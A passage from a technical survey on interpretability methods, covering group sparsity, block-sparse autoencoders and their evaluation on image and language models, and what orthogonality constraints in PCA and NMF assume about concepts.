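If z is not zero, setting the gradient to zero gives z + λz/‖z‖ = u. The two terms on the left point in the same direction, so z is parallel to u and shorter by λ. If u is no longer than λ, the minimum is at zero. Together these cases give the block soft-threshold:

sh_λ(u) = max(1 − λ/‖u‖, 0) · u

The table compares it, for λ = 1, with thresholding each coordinate separately, as the ordinary lasso does.

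| Overlaps u | Length | Block soft-threshold | Each coordinate separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (2.4, 3.2) | (2, 3) |
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.67 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 1.13 | (0.09, 0.09) | (0, 0) |
| (1.2, 3) | 3.23 | (0.83, 2.07) | (0.2, 2) |

The block version multiplies (3, 4) by 0.8 and keeps its direction, while the separate version turns it by about 3°. The separate version turns (1.2, 3) by 16°. On the circle of weekdays, where adjacent days are 51° apart, such a turn moves the reconstruction towards a different day. The third row shows that two weak coefficients can together keep a block active when the separate version would set both to zero.

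The block version still shortens every block it keeps, so (3, 4) has length 4 instead of 5 and the concept seems less present than it is. A penalty on the number of nonzero blocks avoids this because it either leaves a block unchanged or removes it.

Applying the threshold once is not enough when atoms in different blocks overlap, as with the one-step encoders in the previous section. Yuan and Lin instead cycle through the blocks, applying the threshold to what the other blocks leave unexplained. They report that the computation grows dramatically with the number of variables, which is one reason to train an encoder that produces the code in one pass.

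### The prior behind the block count

The group lasso provides a way to select blocks but doesn't explain why concepts should come in blocks. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, derived the block count from a model of how activations arise. In this model, each feature traces out a curve or surface within its own b-dimensional subspace, and an activation is the sum of one point from each active feature, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Each block is on with probability π, and the coefficients of a block that is on are uniformly distributed in a ball of radius R.

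The derivation follows the Bayesian recipe of adding up negative logarithms. A block that is off contributes −log(1 − π), and a block that is on contributes −log π + log vol(R), where vol(R) is the volume of the ball. Its position makes no difference, because the density is the same throughout the ball. Turning on a block therefore always costs the same amount, and the most probable code within the balls minimises

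½‖a − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₂,₀, with λ = σ² log( vol(R)(1 − π)/π )

With σ = 1, R = 10 and π = 0.05, λ is 5.9 for a single atom, 8.7 for a block of two and 11.3 for a block of three. Larger blocks have to explain more to justify their use, but the penalty for a block of two is lower than the total of 11.9 for two separate atoms.

These values depend on the units, because the formula compares a probability (of being off) with a probability density (of being at a particular point). With R = 0.1 and the same σ and π, λ for a block of two is −0.5, so the formula rewards turning it on. The result is sensible only when features are strong relative to the noise. Each of its other assumptions can fail too:

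| Assumption | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|
| Contributions from different features add up | If each activation belongs to one region and regions never combine, a clustering model fits better |
| Each feature stays within b dimensions | A curve that bends through more dimensions does not fit in its block, so other blocks represent the rest and the feature splits again |
| The noise is equally strong in every direction | Squared error gives too much weight to the noisiest directions, and blocks may turn on to fit noise |
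| Blocks turn on independently and equally often | Rare features need a higher threshold, and a feature that usually accompanies another needs a lower one when the other is on |
| Active coefficients are uniform over a ball | The penalty also has to depend on where in the block the coefficients lie |
| The dictionary is known, with orthonormal atoms in each block | The result does not guarantee that training will find the right subspaces |

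The uniform distribution is the least important of these. Fel and colleagues note that a Gaussian would only add a squared penalty on the active blocks, and that a density falling exponentially with the block's length leads to the group lasso. None of these distributions describes a ring, because they all give the empty centre of the weekday circle at least as high a density as the circle itself. The prior therefore identifies the plane but not the shape within it.

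The assumption of a known dictionary matters most for interpretability, where finding the dictionary is the main problem. The proof shows which penalty suits data that fit the model, without establishing that real activations fit it. Fel and colleagues present the model as a hypothesis.

The penalty can also group features that do not belong together. Latitude and longitude are reducible under Engels and colleagues' definition, but most place names activate both, so putting them in one block lowers the number of active blocks from 2 to 1. Group sparsity therefore favours grouping features that are active together, whether or not they form a single concept. Unused dimensions in a block can also hold unrelated features that never occur together, without increasing the penalty when either is active. A two-dimensional block is therefore only a candidate for a two-dimensional concept until it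 has been tested for whether it splits into simpler features.

### Why only the length of a block counts

Within a block, the atoms are no more than a choice of axes. For any b × b rotation Q,

z_gD_g = (z_gQᵀ)(QD_g)

so one can rotate a block's atoms and coefficients together without changing its contribution. A penalty that reflects the concept and not the choice of axes has to give all these versions the same value. Rotation can take a vector to any other vector of the same length, so the penalty can depend only on ‖z_g‖.

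The sum of absolute values fails this test because it changes when the axes rotate, as in the toy example at the start. For the coefficients (3, 4), rotating the axes so that the first points along this vector reduces the sum from 7 to 5, while the block's length stays at 5.

Rotations therefore remain possible, but only within each block. For 20 atoms in ten blocks of two, a group penalty generally leaves ten free angles, while a squared penalty leaves 190. Because of this freedom, people should not interpret individual atoms within a block. Fel and colleagues instead use the block's length to measure how strongly the concept is present. To describe how the concept varies, they apply PCA to the block's contributions and read the coefficients along the resulting axes.

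A ReLU on each coefficient would undo this. It forces all b coefficients to be non-negative, which confines the contributions to a cone. For two atoms at right angles, this cone is a quarter of the plane, so covering a circle would take four blocks. A wider angle helps, but the cone of two atoms always covers less than half the plane, so the circle would still need at least three blocks. The coefficients in a block should therefore be able to take either sign. The block's length is never negative, so it can still represent a concept as either absent or present to some degree. With blocks of size one, a block's direction is just its sign, and choosing the longest blocks amounts to AbsTopK.

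### Three ways to build a block-sparse autoencoder

Finding the best set of blocks is NP-hard, so practical methods have to approximate it. Fel and colleagues proposed three autoencoders, which they call featurizers. All three reconstruct the activation as zD but compute the code z differently. In the table, Π keeps the m longest blocks and sets the others to zero, W and c are trained weights and biases, and γ is a single trained number.

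| Featurizer | Code | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Π(aW + c) | The squared entries of each D_g add up to at most 1 |
| Grassmannian | Π(γaDᵀ) | The atoms within each block are orthonormal |
| Group lasso | sh_θ(aW + c), with a trained threshold θ for each block | The training objective includes λ‖Z‖₂,₁ |

The vanilla featurizer is the most flexible, because its encoder can learn to correct for overlaps between blocks. But its atoms need not be orthogonal within a block, so the length of the coefficients may not match the size of the contribution. With the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), scaled down to meet the limit, the coefficients (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length, so Π would treat them as equally strong, even though the first contribution is three times as long as the second.

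The Grassmannian featurizer, named after the mathematical space whose points are subspaces, avoids this problem. Its atoms within a block are orthonormal, so the length of the coefficients equals the length of the contribution. Apart from the factor γ, the encoder projects the activation onto each subspace. This makes the length easy to interpret, but when two subspaces overlap, a feature in one also lengthens the coefficients of the other, and the encoder has no separate weights to correct for this. The featurizer doesn't require different concepts to be orthogonal, only the atoms within a block. Gradient steps pull these atoms away from orthonormality during training, and Fel and colleagues found that restoring it every 20 steps was enough.

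These two featurizers select exactly m blocks for every input, however many concepts it contains. The group lasso featurizer lets the number vary but shrinks the blocks it keeps. For the overlaps (3, 4), (0.6, 0.3) and (1, −1), the first two featurizers with m = 2 keep the first and third blocks unchanged. With all thresholds at 1, the group lasso returns (2.4, 3.2), (0, 0) and (0.29, −0.29). The group lasso featurizer's average number of active blocks depends on training, and Fel and colleagues control it by applying the penalty only while the number is above a target.

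### The choice of groups

A group penalty does not specify which coefficients form a group, and that choice determines most of what the prior assumes. In the featurizers, the user sets the number of blocks and their size b, and training determines which directions go into each block. This assumes that every concept has about b dimensions, but it does not assume which concepts exist.

In other methods, the groups consist of inputs. Kim (2011), in *Nonnegative Matrix and Tensor Factorizations, Least Squares Problems, and Applications*, added such groups to NMF in a chapter that shares its title with a 2012 paper by Kim, Monteiro and Park. The rows of A might be documents with known topics, or patients who received different treatments. In the notation used here, let z⁽ˢ⁾ⱼ contain the coefficients of atom j for all the inputs in group s. The method minimises

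½‖A − ZD‖² + α‖D‖² + β Σₛ Σⱼ ‖z⁽ˢ⁾ⱼ‖, with Z ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0

The α term has the same purpose as the limit on the atoms' length in the semi-NMF of Parekh and colleagues. The last term encourages each atom to be either available to every input in a group or absent from all of them. It reflects the assumption that inputs with the same label involve the same concepts, though in different amounts.

For photographs of dogs and buses, this penalty would encourage the coefficients of a fur atom to be zero on every bus photograph. A single photograph of a dog on a bus can upset that pattern. Once one bus photograph has a fur coefficient of 1, a coefficient of 0.1 on another adds only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005, to the group's length, compared with 0.1 if all the group's coefficients had been zero. Small, spurious fur coefficients can then appear on other bus photographs. Also, because the labels come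 from people, the penalty may have produced any class-specific set of concepts that such a factorisation finds.

Non-negativity does no harm in Kim's groups because each coefficient belongs to a particular input, so the axes have a meaning and need no rotation. It would, however, confine a block of atoms to a cone. Kim proved that one can combine non-negativity with group sparsity by setting negative values to zero and then applying the block soft-threshold. With λ = 1, (3, −4) becomes (3, 0) and then (2, 0).

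The same penalty can apply to groups of columns, for example when documents are available in several languages and each language has its own columns. The penalty then acts on the dictionary and can set all of an atom's entries for one language to zero. This reflects the belief that sources share some concepts but not all. An interpretability researcher could treat several layers or models as the sources, and a group of zeros would then suggest that a concept is absent from that layer or model.

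Groups can also overlap. *Structured Sparsity Through Convex Optimization* (2011) introduces norms that extend the group lasso to this case, and Jenatton and colleagues used tree-structured penalties for sparse coding. In a tree, each atom forms a group with all its descendants. For an animal atom with two children, dog and cat, the groups are {animal, dog, cat}, {dog} and {cat}, and the penalty is the sum of their lengths. Once a specific atom is active, adding the general one barely raises the penalty. With a dog coefficient of 1, adding 0.1 of the animal atom raises it by about 0.005. Adding a specific atom raises it much more, by about 0.105 for 0.1 of the dog atom when the animal coefficient is 1.

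A tree thus encodes the assumption that a specific concept implies its more general ones. This works against feature absorption, in which the dog atom also encodes "animal" and the animal atom stays inactive on dogs. A tree also allows each concept only one parent. A police dog is both an animal and part of the police, so it would need two.

If an atom belongs to several groups that are not nested, adding up the groups' lengths can turn the atom off even when one of its groups needs it. For example, Shafran and colleagues found weekday atoms that share a core of neurons. Suppose each day has a group that contains the core and that day's own neurons. Setting Wednesday's group to zero also sets the core to zero, so Tuesday's atom could not use the core unless every other day's group was active too. The sum of lengths therefore suits a shared part that is present only when all of its groups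 are. To let any single group turn the core on, one can give the core a separate coefficient in each group and add these coefficients together.

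## What block-sparse factorisations find in networks

Fel and colleagues first tested their three block-sparse featurizers on artificial data with known features, so they could check the results. They then applied the featurizers to image models, where nobody knows the true concepts.

### Recovering planted shapes

The artificial data contained 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were line segments and half were curved shapes, such as circles, spheres, helices and Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral). Each feature had its own randomly oriented subspace of up to three dimensions. The subspaces would need about 240 dimensions to avoid overlapping, so they had to overlap. Every input was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen features, with no noise.

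To score a featurizer, Fel and colleagues matched each feature to the block whose activity best predicted the feature's presence. They measured R², the share of the variance in the feature's true contribution that this one block reproduced. The three featurizers scored between 0.93 and 0.97, compared with 0.99 for an oracle given the true active subspaces. A TopK autoencoder scored about 0.53, even though each feature could be matched to as many atoms as its subspace had dimensions.

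The data suit the method because they follow the model from which Fel and colleagues derived the block penalty. All features were equally strong and equally common, and each fitted inside a block. Fel and colleagues also reported each method at its best settings. For the vanilla featurizer, the best settings included four active blocks, the true number of features per input, which a researcher would not know for a real network. The experiment shows that training can find the right subspaces when they exist, which the derivation did not establish, but it cannot show that they exist in real networks.

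*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) repeated the test on nearly identical data and got a weaker result. Its Grassmannian featurizer, with 256 blocks of three dimensions, had a mean R² of 0.77. The reason for the gap is unclear, although the paper used one main configuration instead of the best of many and left out the trained scaling factor γ.

| Method | Features occur independently | Features tend to occur together |
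|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Autoencoder, atoms grouped after training (better of two methods) | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Grassmannian featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Grouping an ordinary autoencoder's atoms after training closed about 70% of the gap on independent features. It did less well when features tended to occur together, because it relies on which atoms are active at the same time. The block featurizer was unaffected, so it does not seem to depend on features occurring independently. Neither experiment varied how common the features were, although TopK autoencoders in the earlier tests recovered far fewer planted directions once frequencies were very unequal.

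### Features that split between blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram found that concepts can split across blocks, even though blocks are supposed to prevent a concept from splitting across several atoms. They trained ten featurizers that differed only in their random starting values. Each segment, sphere, helix and torus almost always fitted into a single block. The other shapes fitted into one block in some runs and needed two in others. Every feature fitted into a single block in at least one run, so none was too complex for the method.

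Using 128 or 512 blocks instead of 256 did not prevent splitting, and allowing more active blocks made it worse. With eight active blocks for four features, every feature split. This is a problem for real networks because the number of concepts varies between inputs, so a fixed number of active blocks will often be too high.

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of blocks that had split a feature. Both blocks began to specialise in the feature after about three passes through the data. At that point, their subspaces overlapped about twice as much as random subspaces. The blocks then moved apart until they covered nearly orthogonal directions of the same shape. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that each block learns mainly from the inputs on which it is active, which reinforces its differences from the other block until neither is redundant, but they say they do not fully understand the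 process.

Their remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from longest to shortest and skips any block that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If the overlap later passes a higher threshold, the block that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. This raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90 on the data with correlated features. The rule assumes that strongly overlapping blocks represent the same concept. In a network with superposition, it could suppress one of two different concepts whose subspaces overlap.

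### Sums and mixtures

Two other methods with multidimensional units did worse on the planted data of Fel and colleagues. One is the mixture of factor analysers, which *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies to language models. It divides activation space into regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation, and assumes that every activation comes from one region. When the region is uncertain, it averages the regions' reconstructions with weights that add up to 1.

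The mixture takes a weighted average of contributions, so it cannot represent two concepts that are present together. Suppose one feature contributes (1, 0) and another contributes (0, 1), so the activation is (1, 1). Equal weights give (0.5, 0.5), and no weights that add up to 1 give (1, 1). On the planted data, the mixture's R² was 0.38. When Fel and colleagues kept the subspaces it had learned but added their contributions, R² rose to 0.88, so the mixture had found useful subspaces but combined them in the wrong way. Fel and colleagues call this repair a heuristic, because adding regions contradicts the probabilistic model that produced them.

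The other method is SMixAE, an autoencoder that Francel proposed in 2026. It does add up contributions from several groups, but it scored only 0.71. It applies a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers, and it selects active groups across a whole batch instead of separately for each input. Fel and colleagues raised the score to 0.85 by removing the leaky ReLU and selecting the longest blocks for each input. The improvement fits the earlier argument that a rectifier confines a block to a cone, but they made both changes together, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

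These comparisons test how well each method handles sums, because the data are sums. If a network's activations fall into separate regions, a mixture would describe them better than a sum of blocks would.

### Choosing the size of a block

Reconstruction error cannot determine how many dimensions a block should have. A three-dimensional block can represent everything a two-dimensional block can by leaving one direction unused, so if the number of blocks and the number of active blocks are fixed, the lowest achievable error never rises as blocks grow. In practice, Fel and colleagues found that larger blocks, more blocks and more active blocks all improved the fit on DINOv3, an image model trained without labels.

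They turned to description length, which charges for the extra dimensions. Part of the cost is saying which blocks are active. Naming m active blocks out of G takes

log₂ (G choose m)

bits. Naming 10 active blocks out of 1,000 costs about 78 bits. If the same 3,000 directions are separate atoms and 30 are active, naming them costs about 239 bits. Both codes contain 30 coefficients, so the blocks save 161 bits, provided that the atoms really do switch on in those groups of three. If each concept needs only one atom from its block, the other 20 coefficients are wasted.

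The number of bits needed to send a coefficient depends on the precision required. If its variance is σ² and the permitted squared error is δ, it takes roughly ½ log₂(σ²/δ) bits. A coefficient with variance 16δ takes 2 bits, and one with variance below δ need not be sent. The same formula applies to the remaining error, so enlarging a block shifts bits from the error to the coefficients.

To choose δ, Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and checked when simple classifiers trained on the original activations began to fail. Image classification and segmentation were almost unaffected until R² fell to about 0.8, while depth estimation required about 0.9. The main comparison therefore permits an error of 20%.

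Fel and colleagues trained 288 featurizers with blocks of 1 to 32 dimensions. A featurizer with one-dimensional blocks is an autoencoder with signed coefficients. The Grassmannian version gave the shortest description with blocks of two to four dimensions, and the best size fell as the number of blocks grew. For the vanilla version, the best size was between one and three, depending on the settings. One-dimensional blocks were therefore sometimes the most compact choice, which weakens the general claim that all three featurizers describe activations more compactly than autoencoders do. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the minima in description length are shallow, and treat the advantage of moderately sized blocks as more reliable than any exact number.

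The description became shorter because the drop in the remaining error saved more bits than the extra coefficients and larger dictionary added. A model with blocks of three has three times as many atoms and active coefficients as the autoencoder on the same curve. The saving in the example above also does not explain these results. Each curve in the comparison fixes the number of blocks and the number of active blocks, so identifying the active blocks takes the same number of bits at every block size.

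Fel and colleagues used the stable rank to measure how many of its dimensions a block uses. The stable rank is the total variance of a block's coefficients divided by the variance along their strongest direction. Its average levelled off near three, even when blocks had 16 dimensions. The effective rank, which is based on how evenly the variance is spread, can be higher. For variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 2 and the effective rank is 3.4. At 16 dimensions, the effective rank was about 10 for the vanilla and Grassmannian featurizers and about 3 for the group lasso. A stable rank near three therefore means that a few directions dominate a typical block, though the other 13 may also carry some variance.

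### Reading a block

Because a block's length measures presence, its direction is free to show which variety of the concept an input contains. Suppose a two-dimensional block has these coefficients on three image patches:

| Coefficients | Length of the block | Overlap with a single atom at (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |
| (−4, 3) | 5 | 0 |

The first two patches show the same variety at different strengths. The third shows a different variety as strongly as the first, but the single atom does not detect it at all.

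Fel and colleagues display a block by drawing its length as a heatmap and converting its first three PCA coordinates into red, green and blue. On photographs of rabbits, one block covers the face, with the nose and the eyes in different colours. Another covers both cabbages and cauliflowers. When they synthesised images to match points along a path through this block, the images changed gradually from leaves to florets.

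PCA's axes may not mean anything individually. If the contributions are spread evenly around a circle, every direction in the circle's plane captures the same variance, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. Only the angle around the circle is then meaningful, and a person still has to notice that the shape is a circle.

### Curves, lighting and steering in image models

InceptionV1, an early and closely studied image classifier, has neurons that each respond to curves at a narrow range of orientations. Researchers later used an autoencoder to find atoms that fill most of the gaps between those ranges. Fel and colleagues found a single Grassmannian block that was active at all orientations and reconstructed the whole family of curve features.

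The block had 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. To see how the block used them, Fel and colleagues rotated an artificial curve through 360° and split the block's contribution into Fourier harmonics. The first harmonic, which completes one cycle per full turn of the curve, accounted for 59% of the variance. The second and third, which complete two and three cycles, accounted for 18% and 12%. The second harmonic is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180°, which could explain why some neurons respond to both. When the researchers replaced everything except the first harmonic with random noise of equal energy, the second and third each fell to 0.04%, so noise did not produce them.

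Each harmonic occupies two dimensions, so these three need six. A featurizer with three-dimensional blocks, the size that suits an average DINOv3 concept, would have to split this one across blocks. The harmonics also do not show whether the network has one curve feature or many, because a ring of neurons that each respond to a narrow range of orientations would trace a closed path with several harmonics too. The block describes the family more compactly than separate atoms do. But Fel and colleagues also call the many atoms an artefact of the autoencoder, a stronger claim that would need evidence that later layers use the orientation as a single quantity.

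To find concepts in DINOv3 that do not belong to any one object, the researchers rendered 12 objects under a simulated sun that moved across the sky and looked for blocks that varied with the lighting. One block's length followed the amount of sunlight on the object at every elevation of the sun, and another tracked the amount of shadow. Both responded on all 12 objects, which is good evidence that they represent lighting and not particular shapes. It is weaker evidence that blocks are needed instead of single atoms, because brightness is a single quantity that one atom could track.

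Blocks also detected ImageNet classes better than single atoms did, but the comparison favoured blocks because the researchers used labelled images to fit the best direction within each block for each class, whereas a single atom has no direction to fit. In a comparison that did not depend on labels, with 64 active blocks, maps of where each concept occurs were about five times smoother for blocks of four than for single atoms. This is consistent with a block staying active while the concept changes gradually across an object.

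Fel and colleagues ran steering experiments on SDXL, a model that generates images from text. They prompted it for a pretzel and held the pretzel block at a chosen value during four steps of generation. Different values produced different pretzels. For blocks related to hats, men and coffee, they fitted a grid to the curved cloud of real activations and generated an image at each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar images. These results are causal evidence that position within a block affects the output, but they are selected examples with no measure of success.

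Jerpelea and Ananthram reached a more cautious conclusion about real networks. They trained featurizers with three-dimensional blocks on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model that links images and text. In artificial images, they found blocks for colour, position and orientation, and removing blocks affected the features those blocks represented. But most features had split across several blocks, so they had to remove quite a few together to see the effect. They describe these experiments only briefly.

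### A low-rank penalty for language models

The main evidence on language models comes from the subspace-aware sparse autoencoder of Dalili and Mahdavi. Like the vanilla featurizer, it keeps the longest blocks, but it adds a penalty that discourages them from using dimensions they do not need. If W_g contains the encoder weights for block g, then W_gD_g is the matrix that turns an activation into the block's contribution. The method minimises

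average of ‖a − zD‖² + λ Σ_g ‖W_gD_g‖_*

The last symbol is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how much the matrix scales inputs along each singular direction. The penalty works like an ℓ1 penalty on dimensions because it can shrink unneeded singular values to zero.

The penalty also discourages splitting a concept across blocks. Suppose a concept is spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and λ is 0.1. A single block that reproduces the circle with radius w has an error of (1 − w)² and a penalty of 0.2w. Their total is lowest at w = 0.9, where it is 0.19. If two blocks each reproduce half of the inputs, the penalty doubles and the lowest total rises to 0.36.

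Dalili and Mahdavi proved a general version of this result. For one feature spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, with one active block of sufficient size and λ below t²/d, every optimal solution uses a single block that recovers the correct subspace exactly. The proof does not cover sums of features or show that training reaches an optimal solution. On artificial data with known subspaces, the penalty lowered the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still above the correct value of 1.

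The GPT-2 experiments compared 4,096 blocks of six atoms with ordinary autoencoders that had the same total number of atoms. The table compares the block-sparse method with the best ordinary autoencoder on each measure. Two of the measures concern feature absorption, in which specific atoms activate in place of a general one.

| Measure | Best ordinary autoencoder | Subspace-aware autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
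| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 21.4% | 8.7% |
| Mean absorption within concept families, such as weekdays (lower is better) | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Accuracy in predicting which member of a family is present | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Automated interpretability | 88.4% | 83.2% |
| Language-model performance preserved by the reconstruction | 99.7% | 98.7% |

The scoring explains part of the advantage on concept families. It treats a whole block as one unit but each ordinary atom separately, so one weekday cannot absorb another within the same block. Shrinking the blocks from six atoms to two raised family absorption to 43.4%, close to the figure for ordinary autoencoders. The prediction test allowed one block or up to six ordinary atoms, so a dictionary with one atom for each month could use only six of the twelve. Scoring is less likely to explain the first-letter result,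 because that test scored individual coefficients for every method. However, the training differed, as only the subspace-aware model had normalised inputs and a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start.

One possible reason for the lower interpretability score is that a single description of when a block is active has to cover several related things, such as all the months, and so may predict the block's activity less well.

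Steering provides stronger evidence that the blocks affect the model's output. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the block that best separated month names from other words. For prompts that normally lead to a month, removing the block's subspace from the activation lowered the probability of a month name from 86.1% to 40.9%. For prompts that rarely lead to one, adding the block's direction at the higher of two strengths raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7%. With random directions of the same size, it was 5.9%. The results for weekdays were similar. Removing the block left almost half of the original probability, so the block did not contain everything the model used to predict months.

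This evidence covers one layer in each of two language models, and the causal tests use months and weekdays, which researchers already knew to form circles. It does not show how much of a language model's activity could be described well with blocks. Fel and colleagues tested their own featurizers only on image models, and they suspect that block sparsity would be a mismatch if applied directly to language or video. They argue that other structures, such as hierarchies or structures that change over time, would need different kinds of units.

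### Blocks that join separate concepts

In GPT-2, Dalili and Mahdavi found a block that responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region. The block could represent a broader concept of time, or it could just group four separate concepts that appear in similar texts. This arrangement is consistent with both interpretations, and the low-rank penalty doesn't distinguish them because it is the same whether two perpendicular directions share a block or are in separate blocks.

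In data with planted features, Jerpelea and Ananthram found that one block can contain unrelated features, with up to three separate line segments in a three-dimensional block. They saw a related problem when they used one shared code to reconstruct the activations of two artificial "models", with a separate dictionary for each. A block often contained a feature found only in the first model and an unrelated feature found only in the second, in different dimensions. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer.

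Jerpelea and Ananthram also tried mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional blocks, so that single atoms could represent segments and blocks of three could represent spheres. The larger blocks tended to have longer coefficient vectors and ended up representing most of the segments. Dividing each length by the square root of the block's size favoured single atoms instead, and two other selection rules also failed. The researchers calculated that the right assignment of features to blocks would have given a lower loss than blocks of equal size, but training did not find it. Features settled into blocks early, and moving one later would have raised the loss for a long time before lowering it.

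## What orthogonality assumes about concepts

Group sparsity lets one concept occupy several directions. Orthogonality concerns how different concepts relate to each other, and usually means that their directions are at right angles. But researchers use the word for four constraints, which reflect different beliefs:

| Constraint | In symbols | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal atoms | DDᵀ = I | Different concepts have directions at right angles |
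| Orthogonal codes | ZᵀZ is diagonal | Concepts are uncorrelated across inputs, or never occur together |
| Orthonormal frame inside a block | D_gD_gᵀ = I for each block g | None about different concepts (it makes a block's length meaningful) |
| Near-orthogonal atoms | dᵢ·dⱼ close to 0 for all i ≠ j | Concepts outnumber dimensions and must overlap, but only slightly |

PCA produces orthogonal atoms and orthogonal codes, but a factorisation can have one without the other. In the toy example at the start, the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but the columns of the code, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), are not, because the third input uses both atoms.

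When atoms are orthonormal, meaning orthogonal and of length 1, the best code for an activation a is just aDᵀ, its dot product with each atom. Changing one coefficient does not affect the other dot products. *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe et al., 2024) uses dot products to locate both PCA and NMF concepts in new images. This gives the exact code for PCA, but NMF atoms are usually not orthogonal, so their dot products can differ from the best coefficients.

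### Two concepts 60° apart

Orthogonal atoms mislead when the network's own directions are not orthogonal. Suppose it represents two concepts by c₁ = (1, 0) and c₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which are 60° apart. Half of the inputs have the activation c₁ and the other half have c₂. PCA without centring looks for orthogonal directions that capture as much of the activations' squared length as possible. For two equally common unit vectors at an angle θ, these are:

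- the direction of their average, which captures (1 + cos θ)/2 of the squared length
- the direction of their difference, which captures (1 − cos θ)/2.

Here the directions are (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), with shares of 75% and 25%.

| Activation | Code from PCA | Code with c₁ and c₂ as atoms |
|---|---|---|
| c₁ | (0.87, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| c₂ | (0.87, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Both codes reconstruct the activations exactly, but neither PCA component is one of the concepts. One component is the average of the two concepts and has the same coefficient on every input. The other is their difference, which makes them look like opposite ends of one scale. Removing either component changes both concepts equally. Centring the data first removes the average and leaves only the difference, with coefficients of −0.5 and 0.5.

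Other constraints find the right atoms here. K-means returns c₁ and c₂ because each input contains exactly one concept. With unit-length atoms, the ℓ1 penalty is also lower for c₁ and c₂ than for the PCA atoms, because the absolute values of the coefficients sum to 1 per input instead of 1.37.

PCA can fail even when the concepts are orthogonal. At θ = 90°, each concept direction captures half of the squared length, as does each direction in any other orthogonal pair. PCA's axes are then arbitrary, and it may return the average and the difference again. If one concept occurs in 60% of inputs and the other in 40%, the shares differ and PCA finds both concepts. When the shares are nearly equal, a few extra inputs can rotate the axes substantially. PCA therefore needs concepts that are orthogonal and have clearly different variances, which their meanings don't guarantee.

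### Uncorrelated or never together

What it means for codes to be orthogonal depends on whether they are centred. In the 60° example, the correct codes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their columns have a dot product of zero. Subtracting the means gives (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the correlation between the columns is −1, because when one concept is present the other must be absent.

Without centring, orthogonality between non-negative codes means two concepts never occur together. With centring, it means on-off concepts occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. Dogs and leashes meet neither condition, because they appear together more often than chance predicts.

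Uncorrelated codes also leave the axes undetermined. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes all coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance, which creates the tie described above in every direction. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (2023) notes that any rotation of whitened data is still white. Independent component analysis chooses a rotation using higher-order statistics, under the stronger assumption that the components are independent.

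Labels can also determine the choice of axes. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) replaces a normalisation layer in an image classifier with whitening and a trained rotation that aligns the axes with labelled concepts. Whitening only keeps the axes uncorrelated, so their meaning comes from the labels.

### Non-negativity and orthogonality together

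As noted at the start, a non-negative code with orthogonal columns can use at most one atom per input. To see why, let u and v be non-negative vectors with u·v = 0. The dot product is the sum of the terms uₚvₚ, and since none of them is negative, they must all be zero. At each position p, at least one of the vectors is therefore zero, so their supports (the positions of their non-zero entries) are disjoint. The same proof applies to the atoms if they are non-negative and orthogonal.

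If the atoms are orthogonal, each neuron therefore belongs to at most one concept, and if the columns of the code are orthogonal, each input contains at most one concept. In Lee and Seung's encyclopedia experiment, orthogonal atoms would prevent the word "lead" from belonging to both the topic about metals and the one about people and rules. Orthogonal code columns would prevent the article on the United States Constitution from combining the topic about courts with the one about presidents and Congress.

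Orthogonal NMF usually places the constraint on the code:

minimise ‖A − ZD‖², with Z ≥ 0, D ≥ 0 and ZᵀZ = I

Ding and colleagues linked orthogonal NMF to k-means in 2006, and *Notes on Low-rank Matrix Factorization* (2015) describes the two as equivalent. *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering* (Pompili, Gillis and colleagues, 2012) showed that they are exactly equivalent only if all the non-zero entries in each column of Z are equal. Orthogonal NMF does not require this, so inputs in the same cluster can contain different amounts of the cluster's concept.

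To see the effect, rescale the atoms to length 1. The best coefficient for an input a assigned to atom d is a·d, which leaves a squared error of ‖a‖² − (a·d)². Minimising the total error therefore means maximising the sum of

(a·d)² = ‖a‖² cos²(a, d)

over all inputs, each paired with its own atom. One algorithm alternates between two steps. It assigns each input to the atom at the smallest angle, then replaces each atom with the direction that captures the most squared length in its cluster.

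For example, k-means and orthogonal NMF split the activations (2, 1), (20, 10) and (1, 2) into two clusters differently. K-means groups (2, 1) with (1, 2) because they are closest together, while orthogonal NMF groups (2, 1) with (20, 10) because they point in the same direction.

Pompili and colleagues recommend orthogonal NMF when the length of an input should not affect its cluster and longer inputs are more reliable. Examples include documents on a single topic and satellite image pixels that each show one material. A long document uses roughly the same mixture of words as a short one on the same topic, and gives a better sample of that mixture. In artificial data with these properties, orthogonal NMF found the clusters more accurately than k-means or a version of k-means that ignores length.

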